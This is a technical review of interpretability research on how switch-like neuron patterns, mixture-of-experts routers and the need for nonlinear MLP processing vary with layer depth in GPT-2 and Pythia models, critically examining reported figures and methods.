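# How Routing Structure Changes with Depth in Language Models

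## Layers, neurons and the meanings of routing

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most are transformers, which are stacks of layers that have the same design but different learned numbers. Each token passes through every layer. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model behind many of the findings discussed here, has 12 layers and 124 million learned numbers. The largest GPT-2 model, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers.

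Training leads early and late layers to do different jobs, though nothing in that design requires it. Some researchers look for neurons that act as switches, which turn on for tokens needing heavy processing and stay off for the rest, or the reverse. Some of these studies report that the switches become easier to interpret in later layers. Other researchers measure what whole layers contribute. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers in several model families and proposed four stages of processing. Early layers join word fragments into entities, the next ones build up features of the text, layers past the halfway point turn those features into candidate next tokens, and the last ones sharpen the result. They present the stages as a hypothesis, with fuzzy boundaries.

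The question is whether readable switching structures appear step by step as a token moves up the layers, and whether they match what researchers know about those layers from other evidence. The word "decision", often used for what happens near the top of the stack, means settling on a next token and doesn't imply deliberation.

### One pass through the model

The model first looks up a vector for each token, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. If h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, the layer makes two additions:

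h_mid = h + Attention(h, streams of earlier tokens)

h_out = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the vector before each of the two steps. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. The two formulas omit it for readability.

Attention is where tokens exchange information. For the token at position i, each attention head computes a weight a_ij for every position j up to and including i, and adds

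Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V h_j

to the stream, where W_V and W_O are learned matrices. To get the weights, the head compares a learned projection of h_i with a learned projection of each h_j and passes the scores through a softmax. A softmax exponentiates every score and divides by the total, which leaves positive numbers that sum to one.

The MLP, or feed-forward half of the layer, works on each position separately:

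MLP(x) = W_out GELU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

In GPT-2 Small, W_in has 3,072 rows, one per neuron. A neuron's activation is the dot product of its row with x, plus its entry of b_in, passed through the GELU function. W_out has one column per neuron, and the MLP's output is the sum of these columns, each scaled by its neuron's activation, plus the constant b_out. A neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the sum, so a pattern of active and inactive neurons can amount to a choice of processing path, even though the hardware computes all 3,072 neurons for every token.

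After the last layer comes the conversion to probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U LayerNorm(h_final))

W_U has one row for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The scores that enter this softmax are the logits.

### Why a neuron can look like a switch

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined GELU(z) as z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. They derived it from a random gate that multiplies the input z by 1 with probability Φ(z) and by 0 otherwise. GELU is the gate's average output.

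At z = −3, GELU outputs −0.004, so the neuron is practically off. At z = 3 it outputs 2.996, so the neuron passes its input on almost unchanged. At z = −1 the output is −0.159, a shallow dip below zero that a plain on/off description misses. GELU(z) approaches z quickly as z grows. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives a bound for positive z, where the two differ by at most e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), which is 0.0044 at z = 3.

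Any neuron whose inputs mostly lie far from zero will look like a switch. This is true even in a network with random weights, so switch-like behaviour in one neuron is no evidence that training has built a routing system. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, grants this and looks instead for coordination between neurons. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small (layer 11, counting from 0), neuron 2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens and neuron 2 on 78.3%. If the two were independent, they would fire together on about 44,200 of 500,000 tokens, but Balogh counted 18,259.

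One such pair is weaker evidence than it sounds. Balogh also drew 1,000 random sets of seven busy neurons and one quiet one, and in 220 of them the quiet neuron and the busy ones were closer to mutually exclusive than neuron 2123 and its seven partners are. None of the random sets matched how steeply neuron 2123's firing falls as more of its partners fire. This steep fall is also absent from an untrained GPT-2 Small, where the neuron fired on about 78% of tokens however many partners were active. These two controls are better evidence of learned structure than the shape of any single neuron's response. They cover only GELU models, and Balogh warns that newer activation functions with an explicit gate, such as SwiGLU, may behave differently.

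A neuron "fires" when its activation exceeds a threshold chosen by the researcher, and that choice can greatly change the measured firing rate. The 11.3% for neuron 2123 comes from counting activations above 0.1. In a follow-up, *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) counted absolute values above 0.1 instead, and the same neuron fired on 70.9% of tokens. The dip may explain some of the gap, since an output of −0.159 passes only the second test. It can't explain all of it, because the follow-up gets 11.3% only with a threshold of 1.0, where the earlier paper reports 6.2%. Both papers use about half a million tokens of the same Wikipedia text, but their firing rates can't be safely compared.

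### Three things that go by the name of routing

People use "routing" for attention, because attention moves information from one position to another. That use plays no further part here.

The second use concerns neurons inside an ordinary MLP. No component of the MLP is designed to sort tokens, but the pattern of active neurons may still sort them, with one pattern for tokens that a simple linear map would handle and another for tokens that need more. This is implicit routing. Researchers have to defend this interpretation of the activity with controls like those above, because the model has no separate part that does the routing.

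In the third use the switch is a physical part of the design. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced the sparse version, at the time between the layers of an older recurrent design. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the form that is standard in transformers. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix W_r to get one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

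g_i(x) = exp((W_r x)_i) / Σ_j exp((W_r x)_j)

The layer keeps the set T of the k experts with the largest weights and outputs

y = Σ_(i in T) g_i(x) E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i. Experts outside T do no work for that token. With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, the weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the layer adds 0.64 times the first expert's output to 0.24 times the second's. Shazeer and colleagues made the cut before the softmax instead of after it. Leaving aside the random noise they add to the scores, that picks the same two experts but rescales their weights to 0.73 and 0.27, so that they sum to one.

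MoE layers typically have 8 to 128 experts, according to Lasy and colleagues, and an MoE model may use only 2–15% of its parameters on a given input. A model without a router, like GPT-2, is "dense", meaning it uses every parameter on every input.

Routers are especially useful for research on depth because their input is easy to isolate. Their scores are a linear function of the residual stream, as *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) points out, so anyone with the router's weight matrix can compute exactly which part of the stream affects the choice of expert. In a dense model, the same vector holds the content and determines what happens to it next, and the two can't be cleanly separated. MoE models also leave a record of each token's expert path, the sequence of experts it visits across layers. Because designers put the routers there, their presence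 can't grow with depth, but the information a router picks up may change from layer to layer, as may how much the output shifts when an experimenter overrides it.

This report covers the second and third uses. In both, "routing structure" means a pattern of activity that sorts tokens onto different processing paths, whether neurons learned it implicitly or a designer built in a router.

### Emergence through depth and emergence in training

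"Emergence" can mean change across a model's layers or change during training, and the two are easy to confuse because both can be described as growth. Balogh's "developmental arc" in GPT-2 Small runs from layer 0 to layer 11 of a trained model whose weights stay fixed. During training, the weights themselves change over many updates. Shazeer and colleagues describe a case in which the router's weights for the experts become more varied as the experts specialise, which lets them specialise further. They added a penalty for uneven use because the same feedback, if unchecked, can also send nearly everything to a few favoured experts.

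The two senses may be connected. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that examples a model takes many training steps to learn also tend to be ones it classifies in its later layers. This correlation across examples doesn't show that structures found in late layers formed late in training. From here on, "emergence" means emergence through depth unless stated otherwise.

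### The main measuring tools

Ablation means removing a component, or setting its output to zero, and running the model again to see what changes. Researchers also replace the output with its average, or with the component's output on another input. Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Zeroing can push the model into states that don't occur in normal use, which may exaggerate a component's importance. Later components also sometimes compensate for the missing one, which hides its importance.

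The usual measure of the damage is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/32 would have a perplexity of 32. In Balogh's test on Wikipedia text, GPT-2 Small has a perplexity of 32.3, which rises to 37.7 with the last MLP zeroed.

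In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A powerful enough probe can also learn the task by itself, so careful researchers compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on scrambled labels.

Two further tools turn an intermediate residual stream into a guess at the next token. The logit lens applies the model's own final step early:

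LogitLens(h) = W_U LayerNorm(h)

This is what the model would output if all remaining layers added nothing. It works fairly well on GPT-2 and poorly on some other models. According to Belrose and colleagues, one cause is that later layers add something far from zero on average, so leaving them out gives the final step an input unlike any it met in training. Another is that the same feature can take a different form in the vector at different depths. On two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often just the input token again. Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, a matrix A and an offset b:

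TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

Training fits the lens parameters A and b to reproduce the model's own final output. It doesn't use the true next token, so it does little to make the lens learn anything the model hasn't.

The choice of lens affects claims about depth. In Balogh's measurements of GPT-2 Small, the logit lens ranks the correct next token first 5.0% of the time after layer 3, while the tuned lens does so 11.7% of the time. Both reach 39.0% at the last layer. Someone using only the logit lens would underestimate how much the early layers contribute to the prediction.

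### Three possible answers

Switching structure might grow gradually, so that the layers just below the top have a weaker version of the top layer's structure. Balogh's first survey of GPT-2 Small comes closest to describing this pattern. It gives a three-phase account in which coordinated groups of neurons get larger towards the top.

Balogh's second survey covers the same twelve layers but concludes that only the last one has readable routing, a pattern Balogh calls "terminal crystallization". The proposed explanation is that the last MLP is the last one that can adjust the prediction. If that's right, deeper models should also show the structure in their last layer. Balogh reached both conclusions on the same small model within a year, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on what counts as structure.

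Finally, there may be no general depth trend, and the pattern in GPT-2 Small may be peculiar to that model. Balogh found no clean equivalent in GPT-2 Medium or Large, and suggests that a narrow MLP might use sharp switching because it lacks room for anything smoother. But the reported figures for the larger models are a weak test, because they cover neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small, and neuron 2123 in one model is unrelated to neuron 2123 in another. The larger models could have switches at other indices, which this check would have missed.

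## How much nonlinear processing each layer needs

Implicit routing only makes sense if some tokens require nonlinear processing in an MLP. Researchers can measure how much they require without looking at individual neurons. They fit the best linear map from the MLP's inputs to its outputs, then measure the map's errors and how much those errors hurt the model's predictions.

### Fitting a linear surrogate

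The widest set of measurements comes from Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, a March study of six models with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each layer, Balogh ran Wikipedia text through the model and recorded 10,000 pairs of vectors: the input x that enters the MLP after LayerNorm, and the output y. The fit looks for a matrix W and an offset b that bring Wx + b as close as possible to y on average. If the columns of X and Y hold the inputs and outputs with their means x̄ and ȳ subtracted, the solution is

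W = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹

b = ȳ − W x̄

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant (0.01 here) that keeps the inversion stable. The map Wx + b is the layer's linear surrogate. It has about an eighth as many weights as the MLP it stands in for.

Solving for W exactly matters because a W trained by gradient descent can make a nearly linear layer look strongly nonlinear. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, scored surrogates by R², the share of the variance in an MLP's output that the surrogate explains on held-out text. In layer 1 of GPT-2 Small, the exact solution reached 0.95, while a linear map trained on the same data by gradient descent had reached only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps. Training was slow because a few directions in GPT-2's activations vary far more than the rest.

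How linear a layer appears also depends on which output is fitted. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) reports linearity scores close to 1 in every model tested when mapping the residual stream before each layer to the stream after it. But a layer adds little to the stream compared with what is already there, so almost any layer looks linear on that test. Subtracting the incoming stream lowered the scores considerably. Fitting a surrogate to the MLP's own output avoids this problem.

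### Two quantities called delta

Balogh's papers use the letter δ for two different things. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* it is the part of the output that the surrogate misses, here called the nonlinear residual:

nonlinear residual = MLP(x) − (Wx + b)

This is a vector, and its length serves as the measure of a token's need for nonlinear processing. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, δ is a difference between two losses, here called the linearization cost:

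linearization cost = loss with the surrogate − loss with the original MLP

The increase in loss from using the surrogate is calculated for each token, and it is negative where the surrogate gives the better prediction. The exponential of the average increase over a text is the ratio of the two perplexities, so an average increase of 0.02 means the surrogate's perplexity is about 2% higher.

The length of a token's residual doesn't determine how much it affects the output, because some directions barely affect the logits and later layers can amplify a short residual. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, compared similar quantities for whole layers, including attention. Yoo replaced each layer's update with a simpler map fitted to similar tokens, then compared the size of the map's error with the shift in the model's output probabilities. The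 average rank correlation between the two was 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2, a compressed relative of GPT-2 Small. For linear maps, the correlation was 0.80 where errors were small and 0.06 where they were large. Claims about routing mostly concern the tokens with large errors, where the residual's length seems to be the least reliable guide to its effect on the output.

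Even leaving the loss aside, how much nonlinear processing each layer of GPT-2 Small appears to need depends on whether one measures the residual's length or its share of the output variance. The residual's average length rises almost steadily towards the last layer. But Whipp found that the surrogate misses 78% of the output variance in layer 8 and only 29% in layer 11, the last layer. The last MLP has the longest residuals partly because its outputs are large. R², the share of variance the surrogate explains, can also mislead because a few output dimensions with huge variance can dominate it.

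### What linearization costs at each depth

To measure how much replacing a layer's MLP with its surrogate changes perplexity, Balogh made the replacement for every token, left the rest of the model unchanged, and tested it on other text. The six models were GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, and four from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Costliest layer |
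|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1 to 23 | 8 (+1.6%) | 23 (+12.3%) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0 to 35 | 5 (+0.4%) | 31 (+3.7%) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 5 (+8.6%) | 2 (+117.9%) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 12 (+3.1%) | 6 (+28.6%) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 6 (+7.4%) | 2 (+31.7%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0 to 31 | 10 (+1.9%) | 0 (+513.2%) |

GPT-2 Medium fits the idea that the need for nonlinear processing is greatest at the top. Replacing the MLP in any one of layers 2 to 15 raises perplexity by 1.6 to 2.5%, while replacing the one in the last layer raises it by 12.3%. GPT-2 Large fits the idea poorly, since no layer's increase exceeds 3.7% and the largest isn't in the last layer. In all four Pythia models, the largest increase among the layers tested occurs in roughly the first quarter of the stack. Replacing the first MLP of Pythia-2.8B multiplies perplexity by six. The increase in that model is under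 4% for layers 7 to 15 and larger again for the last few layers.

The need for nonlinear processing doesn't rise with depth in every model family. If switching neurons exist to handle that need, they should be as likely to appear in the early layers of Pythia as in the late layers of GPT-2.

Some of Balogh's summary statements are stronger than these figures support. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers with figures under 4%, but the lowest figures among the layers tested are 8.6% in Pythia-160M and 7.4% in Pythia-1B. (Balogh tested only five or six layers in each, so lower figures may exist.) Balogh also writes that a pattern of high figures in the first and last layers "replicates exactly across model sizes", but the figure for the first layer of GPT-2 Large is 1.8%. The tables omit GPT-2 Small, the model in which Balogh found the routing neurons.

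Whipp partly fills that gap. In GPT-2 Small, swapping in the surrogate raises perplexity by 1.1 points at layer 1 and 5.5 at layer 10. In Pythia-160M, which has the same width, depth and activation function, the order reverses, with increases of 63 points at layer 1 and 12 at layer 10. Across all twelve layers of both models, R² rises and falls irregularly and follows no common curve. Whipp concludes that training, not architecture, determines how linear a layer is.

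Balogh prefers an architectural explanation. GPT-2 runs attention first and passes the result to the MLP, while Pythia runs both on the same input, which could leave more for the MLP to compute. But the two families also differ in training data and in how they encode position, and Balogh ran no experiment to separate these factors. Whipp's third model, llama-160m, fits this explanation poorly. It runs attention first, like GPT-2, but its layer 1 has an R² of only 0.47, and a swap there makes the model 19 points worse.

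That model also uses a different activation function, SwiGLU, which passes one linear function of the input through a smooth activation and multiplies the result by a second linear function. According to *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026), gated units of this kind are now the norm in language models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. None of Balogh's six models uses them, so the figures in the table may not apply to current models.

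### A gate that picks tokens for the surrogate

Replacing an MLP for every token treats all tokens alike, whereas routing would treat them differently. Balogh therefore trained a small gate for each layer:

g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + v))

The gate is a logistic regression on the MLP's input, with one weight per dimension (the vector w) and an offset v. A token goes through the surrogate if the gate's output g(x) exceeds 0.5, and through the full MLP otherwise. To train the gate, Balogh computed the linearization cost of 25,000 to 50,000 tokens and labelled those at or below the median "linear OK" and the rest "need MLP". Larger gates with a hidden layer did no better overall.

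In the GPT-2 models, the gates sent 25 to 56% of tokens to the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%. But they were poor at telling "linear OK" tokens from "need MLP" tokens. Their AUC, the probability that the gate scores a random "linear OK" token higher than a random "need MLP" token, was 0.54 to 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5.

Balogh attributes this to how unevenly the harm from replacing a layer's MLP is spread across tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median harm is 0.003, but for 5% of tokens it is 0.45 or more. Those 5% contribute at least 0.0225 to the average, which is about the whole average for that layer, so harms and benefits among the other 95% must nearly cancel. A gate can therefore misjudge many tokens without doing much harm overall, as long as it keeps the few most affected tokens on the full MLP. In 2024, Razzhigaev and colleagues had seen a similar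 long tail in the errors of linear fits to some layers of OPT-1.3B.

The skew also lowers the AUC because the labels are split at the median. A token with a penalty of 0.002 can count as "linear OK" and one with a penalty of 0.004 as "need MLP", though the difference is trivial. The AUC therefore mostly measures how well the gate sorts tokens for which the choice hardly matters. It would be more informative to know how well the gate catches the 5% of tokens with the largest penalties, but Balogh doesn't report that.

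A performance drop under 1% is also weak evidence that a gate chooses tokens well. If performance drops 2% when a layer uses the surrogate for every token, sending a random 40% of tokens there should cause a drop of roughly 0.8%. In some layers the gates clearly beat that estimate, which suggests they pick up something about which tokens need the MLP. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Large, the gate sent 53.5% of tokens to the surrogate with a drop of 0.43%, compared with about 0.9% for random choice. In layer 0 of Pythia-1B, it sent 8.2% with a drop of 0.13%, compared with about 2% for random choice.

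The gated model had slightly lower perplexity than the original at 4 of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium and 11 of 36 in GPT-2 Large. Balogh interprets this as the full MLP overfitting at those layers. The largest gains are 0.10% and 0.25%, and Balogh reports the best of several gates for each layer, so some of the gains may be due to chance.

All these figures come from changing one layer at a time, and the effects don't add up across layers. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP in any one of layers 4 to 15 raises perplexity by at most 2.5%. If these increases simply compounded, replacing all twelve MLPs would raise perplexity by no more than 34%, but the actual increase was 246%. One likely reason is that each surrogate was fitted to inputs from the intact model, and replacing earlier layers changes those inputs. Balogh reports that the 23 gates send an average of 39.9% of tokens to the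 surrogates, but doesn't report perplexity for a model with all the gates running together.

Retraining recovers much of the loss. Balogh replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 with fixed surrogates and trained the rest of the model on more Wikipedia text, which brought perplexity 13.5% below that of the original model. A control model that kept those MLPs improved by 14.8% with the same amount of extra training, which weakens Balogh's claim that they are "actively harmful". Only a version with trained gates that mix the MLP and the surrogate beat the control, improving by 17.3%, but its perplexity on fiction rose by 19.7%. These results are decent evidence that the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium can work with less nonlinearity, but weak evidence that removing it improves the model.

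### Context and token identity

In Balogh's tests, the need for nonlinear processing was not tied to particular words, so a lookup table could not do the routing. Thirteen features of each token, including its frequency, part of speech and position, together explained at most 1.3% of the variance in linearization cost at the three layers examined. Balogh had at first thought that something like a word-based rule was at work, because the gates' weights correlated with whether a token was a function word such as "the" or "of".

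Balogh also split the MLP's input into the token's embedding and its context, meaning everything that attention and earlier layers had added to the embedding, and trained a separate gate on each part. At layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, the gate trained on the context had an AUC of 0.605, nearly the same as the 0.609 of the gate trained on the full input. The gate trained on the embedding had an AUC of 0.567.

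That gap is real but small, and it nearly disappears in lower layers (0.575 against 0.568 at layer 12, and 0.538 against 0.533 at layer 1). The "context" part also contains information about the token itself, because earlier layers write it into the stream and subtracting the embedding doesn't remove it. The same table has a "Token Type" column, which the paper never explains, with an AUC of 0.607 at layer 23. If that gate received only a token's category, its result would weaken the conclusion that context carries the signal.

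A test across different texts is more convincing. Balogh listed 221 tokens whose average cost at layer 12 exceeded 0.05 and found 149 of them in other Wikipedia articles. Only 47 of those still exceeded the threshold, and 40 had a negative average cost. The correlation between tokens' average costs in the two sets of articles was 0.041. On LAMBADA, a set of fiction passages, it was −0.062.

Some of this instability is expected, because a token needed only ten occurrences to make the list. An average of ten very skewed numbers is noisy, so tokens picked for high averages will tend to score lower the next time. Token identity could still have a modest effect, but a lookup table built this way wouldn't work.

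These results are about effects on the loss. When Balogh instead sorts tokens by the length of the nonlinear residual, as in the survey of GPT-2 Small, grammatical patterns do appear in the last layer. The two findings are compatible because a word class can reliably produce long residuals without reliably affecting the loss.

### Looking for a smooth pattern in the residual

The residual's form bears on routing more directly than its size does. If a smooth, simple curve describes the residual, switches aren't needed to explain it. Balogh tested this in GPT-2 Small by fitting polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the residuals, using the 10% of tokens with the largest residuals. He reduced each MLP input to its 50 main directions of variation and scored the fits on the 30% of tokens held out from fitting.

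In layer 9, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance, and higher degrees made the fit worse. Balogh then fitted a separate curve to each group of similar tokens, forming the groups in five ways, based on the inputs, the directions of the residuals, or both. The best group reached an R² of 0.021.

The one exception was paragraph breaks in layer 11, where a cubic polynomial explained 45% of the variance on held-out text, and replacing the MLP's output with it left perplexity about the same. Balogh interprets this as a paragraph break triggering one fixed firing pattern with one outcome, which happens to look like a simple curve. It could also be that a single token type covers a small region of the input space, where most smooth functions look simple.

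The abstract says that the fits "never exceed R² = 0.06 for highly nonlinear layers". That holds for layer 9, but the polynomials reached 0.26 in layer 11, which has the longest average residual in the model. This is still a poor fit, but the polynomials did better in the layer with the clearest routing neurons. The five grouping methods and the checks on the fit's settings cover only layer 9.

A failed polynomial fit is weak evidence for discrete routing. A full polynomial in 50 variables has 23,426 terms at degree 3 and 316,251 at degree 4. Only about 7,000 tokens from the top tenth of Balogh's 100,000 are available for fitting, so the higher-degree fits could fail for lack of data, regardless of the residual's shape. Belrose and Rigg (2025) encountered the same growth in the number of terms when deriving exact formulas for such fits in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*,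 and they consider degree 2 the practical limit for large models.

They also provide a contrasting case, which shows that a network of switch-like neurons can look smooth. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits using ReLU neurons, which output exactly zero for negative inputs and so are closer to true on/off switches than GELU neurons are. Quadratic polynomials explained over 95% of the variance in the network's output.

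Whipp added 16 products per layer to the linear surrogates of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. The median gain in R² was below 0.01, and layers where the linear surrogate left more variance unexplained didn't gain more. The products recovered little even in llama-160m, whose MLPs compute about 3,000 products per layer by design. Whipp attributes the unexplained part to "higher-order or distributed structure", meaning more complicated interactions or many small ones spread over the layer. That explanation fits GPT-2 Small's residuals at least as well as discrete switching does. Polynomial fits can't distinguish the two, so evidence for switching has to come from the neurons themselves.

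## Finding routing neurons in all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small

In the first survey of GPT-2 Small, published in March 2026, Balogh looked for switching in the neurons, one layer at a time. The method is to look for neurons that behave differently on tokens the linear surrogate handles well than on tokens it handles less well.

### From tokens to firing patterns

The procedure for a layer has six steps:

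1. Run 500,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through the model. Record each token's MLP input, its MLP output and the activations of all 3,072 neurons.
2. Fit the linear surrogate and compute the length of each token's nonlinear residual.
3. Sort the tokens by that length. Balogh calls the tokens that the surrogate handles well "linear-default" and those that need a slight correction "barely nonlinear".
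4. Compute every neuron's firing rate in both groups, and keep the eight neurons with the largest difference in either direction.
5. Binarize the eight activations by writing 1 where a neuron fires (here, where its activation exceeds 0.1) and 0 where it doesn't. Every token now has one of 256 possible patterns.
6. Divide each pattern's share of the barely nonlinear tokens by its share of the linear-default tokens. This ratio is the pattern's enrichment.

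In layer 11, the eight neurons are 458, 2600, 2032, 2821, 1010, 3, 309 and 1829. Only neuron 2821 fires more often on barely nonlinear tokens. It fires alone 41.1 times as often on these tokens as on linear-default tokens, mostly on function words such as "a", "and", "is" and "the". When it fires with neuron 2600, the tokens are mostly subject pronouns and auxiliaries such as "he", "it" and "had", and the ratio is 13.9. When it fires with neuron 1829 instead, the tokens are function words in past-tense narrative, such as "was" and "his", and the ratio is 17.8. Balogh describes the MLP as "a soft part-of-speech tagger".

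Neuron 2821 is the layer's gateway neuron because it fires in most of the top 20 enriched patterns. Balogh gives the number as 19 in one place and 15 in another. The selection in step 4 almost guarantees a high number. Suppose that a neuron fires on 40% of barely nonlinear tokens and 10% of linear-default ones, and that the eight neurons fire independently within each group. Firing then multiplies a pattern's enrichment by 4 and not firing multiplies it by 0.67, so every pattern with the neuron on is six times as enriched as the same pattern with it off. If only one of the eight neurons fires more often on barely nonlinear tokens, it will therefore fire in most of the top patterns even if it gates nothing.

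The grammatical labels are also tentative. Balogh labeled neurons by the tokens on which they fire most, and acknowledges that nobody has checked such labels against an independent part-of-speech tagger. In the study of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh had found that a similar link between gates and function words did not hold on new text, and recommended testing every such interpretation on a second corpus, but the patterns in GPT-2 Small come from Wikipedia alone.

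### Consensus, exceptions and exclusivity

The second half of the method is a search for neurons that act as a group. Consensus neurons fire for most ordinary tokens and are silent together on tokens that need heavy processing. An exception neuron fires mainly when the consensus neurons are silent. In layer 11, Balogh identifies seven consensus neurons (2, 1245, 1831, 2361, 2460, 2600 and 2928) and one exception neuron (2123).

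In the follow-up, Balogh gives three criteria for a consensus neuron. It must fire on more than 75% of tokens, its firing must differ more than tenfold between the token classes it favours most and least, and its output column must point roughly the same way as the MLP's average output at "high-consensus positions" (a cosine above 0.4). The last criterion is partly circular, since finding high-consensus positions requires already knowing the consensus neurons. A second search with the same criteria recovered all seven.

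Balogh measures how far two neurons avoid each other with a score called exclusivity:

exclusivity = 1 − (tokens where both fire) / (tokens where at least one fires)

Take neurons 2123 and 2 again, which fire on 11.3% and 78.3% of the 500,000 tokens. Independence would give 0.113 × 0.783 × 500,000 ≈ 44,200 joint firings, against the 18,259 that Balogh counted. At least one of the two fires on 429,427 tokens, so their exclusivity is

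1 − 18,259 / 429,427 = 95.7%.

The seven consensus neurons score from 93 to 98% with neuron 2123, but these figures are less extreme than they look. Neurons 2123 and 2 would score 89.0% if they fired independently at their actual rates. The score for this pair can only range from 85.6 to 100%. It would be 85.6% if neuron 2123 fired only on tokens where neuron 2 also fires, the opposite of exclusion, because neuron 2 fires on so many tokens without it.

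Conditional firing rates, computed from the same counts, show the relation more clearly. Neuron 2123 fires on 4.7% of the tokens where neuron 2 fires and on about 35% of those where neuron 2 is silent. The contrast is much larger when all seven consensus neurons are considered together. Neuron 2123 fires on 94.7% of tokens when none of them fires, 56.5% when two do, 10.3% when four do and 0.5% when all seven do. The rate falls with each additional active neuron, a pattern Balogh calls the consensus gradient. Removing the layer 11 MLP also does more harm where fewer consensus neurons fire.

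The seven neurons are also silent together far more often than they would be if they fired independently. They fire on 74.5% of tokens on average, so seven independent neurons would all be silent on at most about 35 of the 500,000 tokens, but Balogh counted 11,358. Their firing is therefore correlated, though the cause could be as simple as a shared response to a few common features of the input.

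(An average of 74.5% also means that at least one of the seven misses the 75% criterion on the first survey's counts. The follow-up uses a different definition of firing.)

The definition of firing matters most for neuron 2123. In the follow-up, Balogh describes its activations as forming two humps, a large one near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. A switch would be expected to produce two humps. But the first survey's threshold of 0.1 is below both, so it should count most tokens in the larger hump as firing. That is hard to reconcile with a firing rate of 11.3%.

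### The twelve layers

Balogh repeated the search in every layer. A dash means the search found no such neuron, and the last column gives the number of top-20 patterns in which the gateway neuron fires.

| Layer | Mean nonlinear residual | Phase | Exception neuron (firing rate) | Exclusivity | Consensus neurons | Gateway neuron (patterns of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 | Scaffold | 2053 (9%) | 94% | 1 | – |
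| 1 | 8.2 | Scaffold | – | – | – | 2882 (19) |
| 2 | 11.4 | Scaffold | – | – | – | 2380 (20) |
| 3 | 11.7 | Scaffold | – | – | – | 746 (17) |
| 4 | 11.9 | Diffuse | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | 13.9 | Diffuse | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | 16.0 | Diffuse | – | – | – | – |
| 7 | 19.2 | Decision | 1990 (8%) | 99% | 1 | 690 (15) |
| 8 | 22.8 | Decision | 589 (27%) | ~85% | 3 | 2406 (15) |
| 9 | 28.1 | Decision | 1999 (15%) | – | – | 2523 (15) |
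| 10 | 35.9 | Decision | 1858 (20%) | ~85% | 3 | – |
| 11 | 44.1 | Decision | 2123 (10%) | 93–98% | 7 | 2821 (15) |

Balogh divides the layers into three phases. In the scaffold phase (layers 0 to 3), residuals are short and single gateway neurons mark the tokens that need a correction, with no group of neurons acting together. In the diffuse phase (layers 4 to 6), Balogh finds no routing neurons and suggests that the nonlinear work is spread over many neurons. In the decision phase (layers 7 to 11), consensus and exception neurons appear, and the groups tend to be larger in later layers. Balogh interprets the sequence as a move from simple feature extraction, through distributed transformation, to complex decision-making.

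Every layer from 7 up has an exception neuron, but none of layers 1 to 6 does. The top layer has the largest group of consensus neurons.

"Gradual" is harder to defend. Layer 0 already has an exception neuron and a consensus neuron, and Balogh describes it as "structurally closer to the decision layers", yet it counts as scaffold. The structure then disappears in layers 1 to 6. Layers 7 to 11 have 1, 3, 0, 3 and 7 consensus neurons. Balogh writes that layers 9 and 10 both lack a clear quorum (a group of consensus neurons), but the table lists three for layer 10. Balogh also writes that all five decision layers have a consensus gradient that falls at every step, which can't mean much in layer 9, where there are no consensus neurons. If layer 10 has no quorum either, the only remaining rise is from one in layer 7 to three in layer 8 and seven in layer 11, with a two-layer gap before the last.

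Gateway neurons fire in 17 to 20 of the top patterns in layers 1 to 3, and in 15 of them in the later layers that have a gateway neuron, so they don't become more prominent with depth.

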